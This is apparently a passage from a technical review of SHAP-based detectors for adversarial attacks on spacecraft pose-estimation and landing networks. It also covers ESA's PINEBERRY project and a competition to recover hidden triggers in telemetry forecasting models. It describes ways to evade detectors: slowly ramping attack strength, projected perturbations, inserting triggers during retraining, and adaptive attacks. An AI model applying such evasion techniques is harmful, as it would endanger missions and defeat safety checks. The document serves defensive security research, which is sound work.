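DeepSHAP gives exactly this result, because the ratio Δy/Δx for a linear connection is simply its weight.

Suppose a feature averages 0.5 over the background samples and has an activation of 0.8 on the current image. If its weights are 2 for one output and −1 for another, its SHAP values are 0.6 and −0.3. An attack that raises the activation to 1.1 changes them to 1.2 and −0.6. The second value is minus half the first on both clean and attacked images. The weights fix the ratios between rows in every column of the table, so its nine rows contain the same 1,000 measurements multiplied by different fixed weights.

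The SHAP table therefore contains no information that the activations lack. Anyone who knows the weights and averages can recover an activation by dividing a SHAP value by its weight and adding the average, if the weight is not zero. A program can produce the table without special explanation software, using 1,000 subtractions and 9,000 multiplications.

The calculation depends on the output layers being linear, which Wang and colleagues do not state outright. They describe these layers as fully connected and name no activation function for them, although they name one for the convolutional layers. Linear output layers are also the usual choice for estimating quantities that can be positive or negative, such as coordinates.

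Rescaling could still affect how well a detector learns. Multiplying the activations by the weights emphasises features that strongly affect the pose, which may make training easier. However, the LSTM multiplies its inputs by its own weights, so it could learn a similar scaling from the raw activations. The raw activations might even work better, because they preserve changes in features that barely affect the pose but may still show traces of an attack.

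The same calculation does not apply to the lander, because several non-linear layers lie between the 16 features and the engine commands, so each feature's contribution depends on the values of the others. Even so, DeepSHAP calculates the table from the 16 activations, the network's fixed weights and a fixed set of background samples. The table may therefore be easier to learn from than the activations, but it cannot contain any information about the input that they lack. In the drone network, the SHAP values also depend on the goal's direction and distance, so they may contain information that the 48 image features do not.

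### The missing comparison

To test whether the explanations matter, a team could train one detector on SHAP values and another on the raw activations, using the same images and the same training and test split. The comparison would be most informative at small values of ε, where attacks are hardest to detect. If the two detectors did equally well, the spacecraft could omit DeepSHAP and monitor the activations directly. The good results reported for SHAP would then be evidence that hidden features reveal FGSM attacks, rather than that explanations help detect them.

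Neither spacecraft paper reports this experiment. Hickling and colleagues argue that without SHAP, the changes in a depth image would be too small for a convolutional network to recognise, but they do not report testing this, for example by training the same detector on the depth images.

Fidel and colleagues list published results for two earlier detectors that use activations. One had an average accuracy of 87%. The other grouped activations into clusters and scored 0.92 on CIFAR-10, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Their SHAP detector scored 0.97 on the same measure. But these figures come from separate studies with different attacks, and the clustering method was tested on only one kind of attack, so the difference in scores may not be due to SHAP.

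Outside image recognition, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) compares a SHAP-based defence for computer networks with an adversarially trained model. The SHAP-based model missed far fewer attacks in one of the tests. Because this compares detection with hardening, it does not show whether SHAP values work better than activations. A brief literature search found no study that trained otherwise identical detectors on each.

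## How well the explanation-based detectors perform

The published detection results measure how well each complete system works, not how much the explanations contribute. The detectors did very well when researchers added the attack directly to the image data. They did worse when a projector cast the attack onto a model satellite, and when a short attack had pushed a simulated lander into unfamiliar states.

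The table gives the average accuracy in each test, meaning the share of all frames, clean and attacked, that the detector labelled correctly. The first two results come from Wang and colleagues and the others from ESA's project summary.

| Task | Test | Detector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous | Simulated approaches | LSTM | 99.21% |
| Rendezvous | Photographs of a mock-up, attack added digitally | LSTM | 96.29% |
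| Rendezvous | Attack pattern projected onto the target | LSTM | 80% |
| Mars landing | Simulation, attack lasts until touchdown | LSTM | 96.06% |
| Mars landing | Simulation, attack lasts until touchdown | Transformer | 97.89% |
| Mars landing | Simulation, attack lasts 30 time steps | LSTM | 90.16% |
| Mars landing | Simulation, attack lasts 30 time steps | Transformer | 92.92% |

### The rendezvous tests

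The simulated test used three approaches from 60 metres to 10 metres. FGSM attacks started at random with a probability of 0.2 and continued for five frames. The camera followed a fixed path regardless of what the pose network estimated. The test therefore shows how well the detector labels individual frames, but not whether its alarms would come early enough to save an approach.

The paper's description of this test is not fully consistent. It gives 2,500 frames per approach and a step of 0.25 metres per frame, but steps of that size would cover the 50 metres in 200 frames. The results also list an accuracy of 99.98% several times, which a single run of 2,500 frames cannot produce because one error lowers the accuracy to 99.96%. The reported accuracies may be averages of two runs.

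For the laboratory test, Wang and colleagues built a one-ninth-scale model of the Jason-1 satellite. A robot arm moved a camera towards the model in a straight line, while a motion-capture system recorded the true positions of both. The team took three sets of 750 photographs, and each set covered about 55 centimetres of movement. Each metre in the laboratory represented about 16.4 metres in space, which combines a factor of 9 for the size of the model with a factor of 1.8 for the difference between the real and simulated cameras.

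The photographs therefore represented distances of 51 to 42, 38 to 29 and 26 to 17 metres. They did not cover the end of the approach, although attacks that began at 10 metres had caused the most misses in the closed-loop simulation. The attacks again started with a probability of 0.2, but this time lasted ten frames.

Accuracy depended strongly on ε. For the simulation, the table shows the range over the three approaches.

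| ε | Simulated approaches | Laboratory photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 99.98–100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.96–99.98% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.98–100% | 98.44% |
| 0.01 | 96.94–99.02% | 90.44% |

The published averages of 99.21% and 96.29% match the results for only the three smallest values of ε. Averages over all five values would be 99.52% and 97.78%. The paper does not mention excluding the two largest values, which slightly lowers the detector's reported performance.

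On simulated images, the detector performed worst at ε = 0.01, but none of the 24 closed-loop attacks at that level made the spacecraft miss its end point. At ε = 0.05, where ten attacks succeeded, the detector made almost no errors.

This pattern may not hold elsewhere. Attacks with ε below 0.05 disturbed the position estimate more on the laboratory photographs than in simulation, and the team ran no closed-loop test on the photographs to see whether the spacecraft would miss. PGD might also do serious damage at ε = 0.01. The team tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.05, where an attack could be strong enough to cause a miss and still escape the detector more often.

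### Missed attacks and false alarms

Accuracy combines two kinds of error, missed attacks and false alarms. Neither the preprint by Wang and colleagues nor the journal version reports them separately. Both divide the number of correctly labelled frames by the total. Their conclusions call the result a detection rate, which usually means the share of attacks a detector catches.

The mix of clean and attacked frames also affects the figure. If an attack can start at any clean frame with a probability of 0.2, an average of four clean frames separates consecutive attacks. Each simulated attack covered five or six frames, depending on whether the five "subsequent" frames include the first. By this estimate, attacks covered 56–60% of the simulated frames and 71–73% of the laboratory photographs. A detector that flagged every frame would have scored the same percentages.

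At ε = 0.5, the detector labelled every simulated frame correctly, so it raised no false alarms on roughly 3,000 clean frames. The false-alarm rate should be the same at every ε, because clean frames contain no perturbation. The detector's errors at ε = 0.01 must therefore be almost entirely missed attacks, about 4% of the attacked frames.

The same reasoning applies to the laboratory photographs, where accuracy was 100% at the three largest values of ε. An accuracy of 90.44% on 2,250 photographs means 215 errors. If all 215 were missed attacks, the detector missed about 13% of the attacked photographs at ε = 0.01.

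Missing some frames matters little if the detector catches others from the same attack, but misses probably come in runs because consecutive frames look almost the same. If misses were independent, an attack on ten frames would go entirely undetected with a probability of 0.13¹⁰, or about one in 700 million. The error rate at ε = 0.01 also varied between approach paths, at about 3% on two and 1% on the third, so some paths may be much easier to attack unnoticed than others.

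False alarms matter more in normal operation, because most approaches will involve no attack at all. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1%. Over 2,500 clean frames, the detector would raise:

2,500 × 0.01 = 25 false alarms

A detector with 99% accuracy would therefore interrupt such an approach repeatedly. Its false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.04% to average less than one false alarm per approach.

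The problem is worse because attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker manipulates 20 frames in one of every thousand approaches. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a thousand approaches would produce about 25,000 false alarms and at most 20 real alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real, so engineers would soon have good reason to ignore them.

The real rate may be well below 1%, since the detector raised no false alarms in the runs at ε = 0.5. But 3,000 clean frames are too few to show that the rate is low enough. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. For 3,000 frames, that limit is 0.1%, or 2.5 false alarms per approach. Neighbouring frames are far from independent, so the true limit is higher.

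The laboratory photographs differed from the detector's training images in lighting and sensor noise, and the pose network's position error was slightly higher on them, but these differences apparently did not cause false alarms. This is encouraging, although each run included only about 600 clean photographs. The team did not test the detector on strong glare, a damaged pixel or the Earth passing behind the target, any of which could occur without an attacker. Testing it on an unattacked approach under varied conditions would be simple and valuable.

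### The black background and the projector

Attacks on the laboratory photographs may have been much easier to detect because of the photographs' black backgrounds. Wang and colleagues replaced everything around the mock-up with black before passing the photographs to the attack program and the network, so every background pixel in a clean photograph was exactly zero. FGSM raises many of those pixels from 0 to ε.

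A very simple program could detect the attack by checking whether the black background pixels are still black, and it would work as well at ε = 0.01 as at 0.5. The detector uses features averaged over the whole image rather than individual pixels, so a faint pattern across a large empty background could change many of those features. The published results do not show how much the detector relied on changes to the background. The team could test this by restricting the attack to pixels that show the satellite.

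A camera in orbit would not capture a perfectly black background, because its sensor adds noise and the Earth may be in view. Software on the spacecraft could remove the background, but this would also remove any part of the attack already in it.

The project's final experiment most closely resembled an attack from outside the spacecraft. According to ESA, the team used a projector to cast the computed perturbation onto the target, and the detector's accuracy fell to 80%. ESA suggests that possible causes include the lighting, the direction of the light, the resizing of the image and the camera's processing.

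Resizing alone could remove much of the pattern. The laboratory camera produced 1920 × 1080 pixel images, but the network took 480 × 270 pixel images, so each network pixel represented a block of 16 camera pixels. A projector can also only add light, whereas FGSM darkens some pixels and brightens others. The projector lights only the target, so any clue in the black background would disappear.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret because ESA does not give the value of ε, the number of images or the share of them that contained the pattern. If that share was the same as in the digital test, a detector that flagged every frame would have scored 71–73%, not much worse than 80%. The summary also does not give the pose error under the projected attack. If the pattern was too distorted to mislead the pose network, failing to detect it would do no harm.

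Quadir's university news article and a case study by Research Plus both give the 99.2% result for simulation and the 96.3% result for the mock-up, but leave out the 80% result. They also describe the detector as comparing images over time. The published rendezvous detector examines each image on its own, so its results don't show how well comparing frames would work.

### The landing tests

The landing tests were closed-loop, unlike those of the rendezvous detector. In the journal paper, Wang and Aouf report the LSTM detector's accuracy over 30 landings at each value of ε. It was at least 98.9% when ε was 5/255 or more, but only 84.0% at 1/255. Errors were rare at the larger values, so most errors at 1/255 were probably missed attacks. The detector would then have missed more than 16% of the attacked frames, because some of the frames were clean.

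As in the rendezvous simulation, these missed attacks were harmless, since all 30 landings at ε = 1/255 succeeded. At ε = 5/255, 18 of the 30 landings failed, and the detector was 98.94% accurate. Wang and Aouf tested nothing between these two values, but landings must start to fail somewhere in that range, and accuracy must rise from 84% to nearly 99%. If landings start to fail at an ε too small for reliable detection, an attacker could make a landing fail without being noticed.

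ESA's summary compares the LSTM with the Transformer in two experiments. When the attack continued until touchdown, the LSTM mislabelled about 4% of frames and the Transformer about 2%. When the attack lasted only 30 time steps and started within the first 130, the error rates rose to about 10% and 7%.

After a short attack, the images are clean again but the lander may be in an unfamiliar state. ESA explains that the detectors then have to distinguish attacked images from anomalies. The extra errors are therefore probably false alarms on clean images, although the summary does not specify this. An unusually strong gust of wind could put a lander in a similar state and cause the same false alarms without an attack.

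The journal paper and ESA's summary do not fully agree. Wang and Aouf describe attacks that lasted 30 time steps or until touchdown, yet report an average of 96.35% for the LSTM. That is close to ESA's 96.06% for continuous attacks and well above its 90.16% for short ones. One possible explanation is that the attacks in the journal paper could start at any point in the descent, and a late attack leaves fewer frames in which the lander can be in an unfamiliar state.

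ESA concludes that the Transformer is the better detector, although the LSTM was slightly more accurate on held-out samples (97.16% against 96.58%). ESA's results suggest that the Transformer may cope better with unfamiliar states, but the summary reports no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

### How closely the tests resemble the training

All the spacecraft detectors were trained on FGSM attacks and tested only on those. High accuracy therefore shows that they can recognise FGSM at the strengths they were trained on, but not that they would detect PGD, a painted pattern or another attack that leaves different traces. An attacker who knows about the detector could also design an attack to evade it, which would be an even harder test.

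Many of the attacks were also stronger than an attacker would choose. Wang and colleagues write that ε should be small enough to make the perturbation invisible, but three of their five values are 0.1 or higher. A value of 0.1 changes pixels by about 25 of 255 grey levels. A simple image-quality check might catch such attacks, so the separate results at 0.05 and 0.01 are more informative than an average that includes them.

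The detector's training and test sets may share near-identical neighbouring images as well as the same views at different values of ε. The images for the pose network came from 13 simulated approaches, each with 2,500 images over 50 metres, so successive images were about 2 centimetres apart. For the laboratory version of the detector, the team shuffled the samples before dividing them. Testing the detector on whole approaches kept out of training would be fairer.

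The simulated approaches and laboratory photographs partly test whether near-identical images inflated the results. Accuracy was 99.90% on the held-out samples from the simulation and 99.52% on the three test approaches, averaged over all five values of ε. For the laboratory version, it was 98.8% on held-out computer-generated samples and 97.78% on the photographs. These drops are small, so any inflation was probably small too. But the test approaches still resembled the training data, with the same satellite, the same rendering program and similar starting points.

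One of the earlier drone detectors had a larger drop in accuracy. The convolutional detector that Hickling and colleagues trained on SHAP images scored 90% on validation samples but only 80% on frames from simulated flights. The team took the training samples for their LSTM detector directly from simulated flights, and that detector scored 91% in validation and 90% in testing. How researchers collect training samples can therefore matter as much as the number of samples.

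These drone results are also easier to interpret than the spacecraft ones because the convolutional detector's flight test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked frames, so random guessing would score 50%. A simple fully connected network, which Hickling and colleagues tried first, reached only 56%, so SHAP values alone did not make attacks easy to recognise. The team counted missed attacks and false alarms separately during testing but published only the overall accuracy.

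Hickling and colleagues call for standard measures because different ways of counting make detectors hard to compare. Some researchers report whether a detector noticed an attack at any time during a whole run, which gives higher rates than judging each frame. Another team reached a detection rate above 99% by leaving unsuccessful attacks out of its results. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent harm, but the spacecraft results include harmless attacks, so the two are not directly comparable.

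Wang and colleagues identify two main gaps in their rendezvous work: how an attacker could physically carry out the attack, and how to correct the pose after an alarm. They also note that an attack's effect depends on the design of the pose network, so results for their modified Darknet-19 may not apply to other networks. Wang and Aouf likewise say they have not examined in depth what the lander should do after an alarm, and they suggest training the landing networks to withstand attacks. Neither paper lists false alarms or attacks other than FGSM as questions for future work.

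### Unfamiliar attacks and later research

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an explanation-based detector for spacecraft or drone sensors on types of attack it was not trained on. *SpIDER* (2026) applies explainable reinforcement learning to satellites, but to detect intrusions into communication networks rather than manipulated camera images. The best evidence on attacks absent from training comes from other fields.

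Results for image classifiers suggest that performance can vary greatly between attacks. Hickling and colleagues report that the SHAP detector built by Fidel and colleagues had detection rates from 12.6% to 100%, depending on the attack and the dataset. Most rates were above 90%, but an average would have hidden the few cases in which the detector failed almost completely. Tests that use only FGSM would not reveal a similar weakness in a spacecraft detector.

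Research on radio signals gives some reason to expect that SHAP values also respond to PGD. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) applied PGD at ε = 0.025 and 0.1 to networks that identify how a radio signal encodes its data, and calculated Shapley values for 128 points in the signal. As ε increased, the values fell and more of them became negative. This fits the spacecraft results, in which weaker attacks were harder to detect. However, a detector trained on FGSM might not recognise the change in a single image, even if it is visible in the average.

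Detectors may be able to recognise new attacks without explanations. *FeatureLens* (2025) presents a detector that uses no information from inside the network under attack. It calculates 51 numbers from the image, describing properties such as edges, texture and the mix of coarse and fine detail, and passes them to a simple classifier. The study reports high accuracy even on attacks that the classifier was not trained on. Measures of fine detail and of brightness changes between neighbouring pixels contributed most.

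*FeatureLens* did not test images from space, where a dark background, harsh shadows and sensor noise could change its 51 image measurements. But it is still a demanding baseline for the rendezvous detector. If those measurements could detect the same attacks on Jason-1 with no more false alarms, a spacecraft would have little reason to calculate 9,000 SHAP values per frame to detect them.

Attackers can also vary the strength of an attack over time. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, study false satellite-navigation signals that gradually lead a drone off course. Their detector checks a sequence of readings for signs of a change and does not use explanations. They compare it with other methods on false alarms, missed attacks and overall accuracy.

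The spacecraft tests do not include gradual attacks, because each perturbation starts at its full ε. An attacker could instead begin at ε = 0.01, where the rendezvous detector was least accurate, and increase ε slowly as the vehicle approached its target. The detector would probably detect the attack once ε reached 0.05, but by then the vehicle might have less room to correct its course.

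## Explanations used by engineers and operators

The detectors for rendezvous and landing pass their explanations to another network. Engineers can also read explanations to check a model before launch or to investigate a failure afterwards, but a table of 9,000 SHAP values is not clear enough for this.

### What a pose network looks for

Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer developed a way to draw the features a pose network relies on (*NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, September 2025). Their method builds a three-dimensional model of the target containing the features that the network needs to work out the pose, whereas an ordinary heat map marks the important pixels in one photograph.

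An image generator, G, receives a pose and draws the target from that viewpoint. The pose network, P, then estimates the pose from the drawing. Training adjusts the generator's weights, w, and leaves the pose network unchanged:

min over w of L( P(G(pose)), pose )

The loss is small when the network P recovers the pose given to the generator G. It doesn't reward realism, so G mainly learns to draw features that help P recover the pose.

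The generator is a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that gives a colour and a density for each point in a scene. The program draws each pixel by following a ray from the camera and combining the colours and densities along it. An antenna therefore has to stay in the same place from every viewpoint, and the generator can't produce an unrelated pattern for each pose.

The team first trained an ordinary NeRF on 200 synthetic images and kept the part that encodes positions. They then trained new colours and densities through the pose network, averaging the gradients from ten images before each of 1,000 updates. This took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

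In a test on SPNv2, a pose network by Park and D'Amico trained on SPEED+, the method produced drawings that mainly showed structural edges and asymmetrical parts, such as antennas, sun sensors and a torque rod (an electromagnet that helps turn the satellite). SPNv2 estimated the pose from these drawings about as accurately as from ordinary synthetic images.

The method also helped identify a badly trained network. SPNv2 normally learns both to find known points on the target and to estimate its pose directly. When the team trained a version on the pose alone, the resulting drawings lost the thin side antennas and gained traces of the solar-panel texture in the synthetic images. Legrand and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had overfitted to its training images. On photographs of a mock-up under a sun lamp, this version's average orientation error was 34.9 degrees, compared with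 15.5 degrees for the normal version.

SPNv2 is no longer the most accurate network on these photographs. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026) reports an error of 1.56 degrees with a network of 840 million parameters. That network may rely on different cues from SPNv2.

An engineer could use Legrand and colleagues' method to look for features that are easy to fake, although their study did not cover attacks. Suppose the drawings show a bright logo on one side of the target. Someone with access to the target before launch could cover or copy a logo much more easily than move an antenna. The engineer could render test images with the logo missing or in the wrong place and measure the pose error. If the error rose sharply, the team could retrain the network on images in which the logo varies.

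The extra test is needed because the drawings show only that certain cues are enough for a correct answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, distinguishes this property, sufficiency, from comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes when the highlighted features are removed. A network could estimate the pose correctly from the edges in a drawing and still be misled by a logo in a real image.

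The method also has limitations. It cannot reveal that a network relies on the background, such as the Earth, because the generator draws only the target's pixels and leaves the rest black. The boundary of the drawn area may give the network the target's outline, whether or not the generator has learned it. A network that relies on sensible cues could still fail under FGSM, because an FGSM perturbation is not a three-dimensional feature of the target.

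### PINEBERRY

ESA's PINEBERRY project applies explanations and security checks to a wider range of models, most of them for use on the ground. ESA started it in March 2024 with KP Labs, a Polish space company, and Warsaw University of Technology. The team wrote two catalogues, one of security risks and one of explanation methods. Only registered users from ESA member states can read them in full, but anyone can read the summaries, *Graphical Introduction to AI Security Risks for Space Applications* (2025) and *Graphical Introduction to eXplainable AI Techniques for Space Applications* (2025). According to Warsaw University of Technology's *AI experts from WUT in the PINEBERRY project*, there is also a comic book for mission operators.

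The security catalogue lists nine risks, including adversarial examples, data poisoning and overreliance, in which people trust a model's output too much. *Towards Explainable and Secure AI for Space Mission Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues, 2025) also describes four software tools from the project. One explains alarms from models that detect faults in telemetry. It gives managers a short account of the cause, while engineers can see a ranked list of the affected readings and a comparison with a normal signal.

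Another tool looks for signs of poisoning in models that forecast telemetry. It divides recent telemetry into time windows and uses Shapley values to estimate how much each window contributed to the forecast. When engineers retrain the model on new data, the tool compares the explanations from before and after. In one example, the old model relied on the normal signal and the retrained model relied on abnormal peaks, which could mean someone had poisoned the new data.

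A genuine change in the spacecraft's behaviour could also shift the explanations. Kotowski and colleagues had no real cases of poisoning to calibrate the tool against, so it is unclear how large a shift should worry an engineer. They intend the tools to inform human operators, not replace them.

Explanations of telemetry faults can also take little enough computation to be produced on board. The method in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* condenses the activations of the reaction-wheel autoencoder into a short list of labelled numbers, which show the type and origin of an anomaly without the need for another neural network. The experiments covered faults but did not include attacks.

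### Hidden triggers

PINEBERRY's best-documented experiment is the Trojan Horse Hunt, a public competition to find hidden triggers in forecasting models. A trigger is a manipulated input containing a pattern that an attacker has made the model respond to in a special way, either by adding the pattern to some of the training data or by altering the weights directly. The model behaves normally until the pattern appears.

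FGSM and PGD exploit weaknesses that a network acquires through training that no one has tampered with, and they need a new calculation for each image. A trigger needs no calculation when it is used, because the attacker has already fixed the pattern. The attacker may not need access to the later input either. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who uses the telemetry pattern of a known manoeuvre as the trigger, so that the manoeuvre itself sets off the false forecasts. In the worst case, these could repeatedly send a spacecraft into safe mode, in which it suspends normal work to protect itself.

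Operators regularly retrain forecasting models as a spacecraft ages and its mission changes, and each retraining is another chance to insert a trigger. The competition simulated a security check on a retrained model. Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* that the auditor may have no access to the new training data, for example because a subcontractor trained the model.

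The organisers used three telemetry channels from 14 years of a real ESA mission, averaged over ten-minute intervals. They trained a clean model to read 400 time points, or nearly three days, and forecast the next 400. The model was an N-HiTS network, a type that ESA's operations centre is considering using. They then retrained 45 copies of the clean model on a small part of the data. For each of 44 copies, they added a different trigger to one-thirtieth of the full dataset. They left the remaining copy without a trigger to test for false alarms.

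Each trigger, T, covered 75 time points, or 12.5 hours, in up to three channels. If X is the recent telemetry, the altered model had to behave like this:

- without the trigger: altered(X) ≈ clean(X)
- with the trigger: altered(X + T) ≈ clean(X) + T

The altered model therefore repeated the trigger in its forecast. Entrants received the telemetry, the clean model and the 45 altered models. They knew the triggers' length and that the models would copy them, but not the triggers' shapes or the delay before the response. For each altered model, they had to submit the trigger's 225 values (3 × 75).

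The score was the average error relative to the trigger's range:

error = average of min( |true value − submitted value| / range, 1 )

A trigger that varies between −0.05 and 0.05 has a range of 0.1, so an answer that is wrong by 0.005 at every point scores 0.05. Lower scores are better. The final ranking used 30 of the 45 models, and entrants could check their progress on the other 15.

The competition ran from May to August 2025 and attracted 217 teams.

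| Answer | Average error |
|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 |
| Organisers' baseline method | 0.150 |
| Third place | 0.057 |
| Second place | 0.051 |
| First place | 0.044 |

A submission of all zeros scored fairly well because 17 of the 30 ranked triggers affected only one channel, so zero was the right answer for the other two channels. The winner's error was about a quarter of the all-zero submission's. Half of the teams did no better than all zeros, and only about a third beat the baseline.

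The winner, a Swiss entrant called AmbrosM, tried 35 simple shapes on each model, adjusted the best one and refined it by gradient descent. Because the models copied their triggers, the program also added a candidate to the telemetry and used the resulting change in the forecast as the next candidate. This process tends to settle on the true trigger once a candidate is near it. The search took just over 13 hours for the 45 models, or about 17 minutes each, while the second-placed method took about an hour in total.

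These results show that an auditor can recover a simple trigger of fixed, known length from a model that copies it. Kotowski and colleagues point out that the leading methods would not scale well to unknown lengths, varying delays or more complex responses. The competition included only one trigger-free model, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate. The second-placed team set its answer for that model to zero by hand after its search repeatedly failed to settle.

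The competition is also weak evidence for explainable AI. The organisers had hoped that some leading teams would compare how the clean and altered models reached their outputs, but the seven whose methods they know all used search and optimisation. A recovered trigger is still useful, because an engineer can plot it and judge whether it looks like sabotage or like the effect of a new sequence of commands.

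Catching a trigger when it appears in the input may be harder than finding it in an audit. *TimeGuard* (2026) compares three existing detectors on forecasting models with hidden triggers. On road-traffic data, their scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.56, where random guessing would score 0.5.

### Heat maps that mislead

A heat map can look convincing and still misrepresent what a network uses. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that some heat maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network at all. This is a problem for spacecraft because pose networks do seem to rely on edges, so an engineer who saw a satellite's edges highlighted would find the map plausible even if it did not depend on the network. The NeRF drawings are better evidence in this respect because the pose network has to estimate the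 correct pose from them.

Researchers still rarely make such checks on heat maps. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) states that people almost always judge heat maps for image segmentation models, which label every pixel, by whether the maps look plausible.

A more direct test is to remove the highlighted region and see whether the output changes. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) did this with detectors of AI-generated and AI-edited product photographs. It compared 17 maps with a random map, which highlights pixels without using the detector. Twelve beat the random map on edited images, but only eight did on fully generated ones. No version of Grad-CAM beat it on either kind of image. Grad-CAM is a popular method that PINEBERRY's ship-detection tool also offers.

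An earlier version of their detector labelled 96 of 100 edited images as real, and no map did better than the random one on that version. If a network barely responds to a manipulation, a map of its reasoning may not help an investigator locate it. The networks and images differ from those on spacecraft, but the test would be easy to repeat on a pose network by covering parts of the target.

Explanations can also be unstable. A tiny change to an input can greatly alter the explanation while barely changing the output. For example, suppose a model estimates distance twice, once from an antenna and once from a panel edge, and reports the larger value. If the estimates are 30.00 and 29.99 metres, the output is 30.00, and a map based on gradients attributes it entirely to the antenna. If a slight change in the image raises the panel's estimate to 30.01, the output changes by only one centimetre,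 but the map now attributes it entirely to the panel.

A Shapley-based explanation would be more stable here. It would credit the antenna and the panel with about 15 metres each in both cases, if a missing estimate counts as zero. Engineers can check for this instability by adding slight noise to an image and comparing the explanations. A large difference would be a reason not to base a conclusion on one map.

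Even an accurate and stable explanation may not improve a person's decisions. Kuturin and colleagues did not test whether their maps help people judge photographs. Spacecraft engineers reviewed PINEBERRY's explanations of telemetry alarms, but Kotowski and colleagues do not report measuring whether the engineers then made fewer mistakes. A persuasive but wrong explanation could increase the overreliance that the project's catalogue warns about.

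### Audits, investigations and live operations

An operator cannot use explanations to supervise a docking when signals take minutes to arrive, because the spacecraft will have acted on many later images before the first heat map reaches Earth. Even near Earth, the operator would need time to interpret the map. Computing the map can also be slow. The one that Kuturin and colleagues chose took 12.4 seconds per image.

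Explanations for audits and investigations can take longer. In its guidance on machine learning in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explanations for users during operation from those for developers, certifiers and accident investigators. It adds that the time available for an explanation depends on who needs it. A 30-minute visualisation or a 13-hour search for triggers is short compared with the months or years it takes to prepare a mission.

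Investigators need the right records, and EASA's guidance includes data recording for this purpose. A spacecraft could save the images its network received, and engineers could compute the explanations on the ground by running those images through a copy of the network. At the image size Wang and colleagues used, 2,500 uncompressed frames would take about 2.7 gigabytes. A satellite in low orbit could send this in one six-minute contact, but a probe near Mars would probably have to select or compress the frames.

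The spacecraft should also save some images straight from the camera. Comparing them with the network's input could reveal a component that altered the images in between. The spacecraft should also record which weights were in memory, since radiation may have changed them. These records are useful only if the attacker cannot rewrite them.

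## Testing a defence against informed attackers and proving robustness

The spacecraft detectors' accuracy figures come from tests on FGSM attacks that were not designed to evade them. An attacker who knows about the detector can search the vast number of altered images within ε of any original, and needs only one that misleads the pose network and goes undetected. High accuracy on FGSM images does not rule out such an image.

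Engineers have good reason to assume this kind of attacker. Anyone with enough access to set exact pixel values could probably obtain both the detector and the network it protects. Wang and colleagues have also published their detector's layers, inputs and training procedure.

### The record of published defences

An attack is adaptive when its designer knows both the model and its defence. Few published defences have survived one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists three reviews. In an early one, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined. Another team studied nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the harmful images. Adaptive attacks got past all seven. In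 the most recent review, researchers broke all thirteen defences they examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the total number of broken defences at more than 50.

These counts may overstate the failure rate, because researchers tend to pick defences they expect to break. This is less of a concern for the 2018 review, whose nine defences came from a single conference. Most of this research is on image classifiers, but there is no obvious reason a detector attached to a pose network would be harder to evade.

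Adversarial training has kept part of its measured protection. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison still labels about three-quarters of the test images correctly under AutoAttack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) nevertheless describes the method's limits as significant and concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write mainly about language models, but they call even the older problem of small pixel changes "largely unsolved".

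Detectors that rely on explanations have an extra weak point because attackers can target the explanations themselves, as the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes. Even attacks that don't target the explanations can be hard to tell from clean data. *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* applied FGSM to two networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic. Accuracy fell from 96% to 61% for one and 51% for the other, and PGD exposed greater weakness than FGSM. The attacks changed the SHAP values, but in larger tests the values for clean and attacked inputs overlapped. An attacker who tried to increase that overlap would presumably be even harder to detect.

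### What a sound test contains

Engineers first have to state a threat model that specifies who the attacker is, what they know, which inputs they can change and by how much. Weber and Franke, in *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*, offer a starting point by matching eight sources of threat to six uses of AI in space missions. They expect professional hackers, state-sponsored actors and insiders to use adversarial examples against satellite images, but only insiders to use them against telemetry. Outsiders could still feed a sensor false signals.

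Weber and Franke also found in early 2024 that two catalogues of attack methods, MITRE ATT&CK and ESA's SPACE-SHIELD, contained nothing specific to AI, so a spacecraft team could not simply copy a threat model from them. MITRE's separate catalogue for AI, ATLAS, now lists 84 techniques, according to *Auto-ART* (2026).

The test attacks should be stronger than FGSM and correctly implemented. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed tests can invalidate a robustness claim. It presents AttackBench, a protocol for finding the attack implementations that come closest to a model's true worst case.

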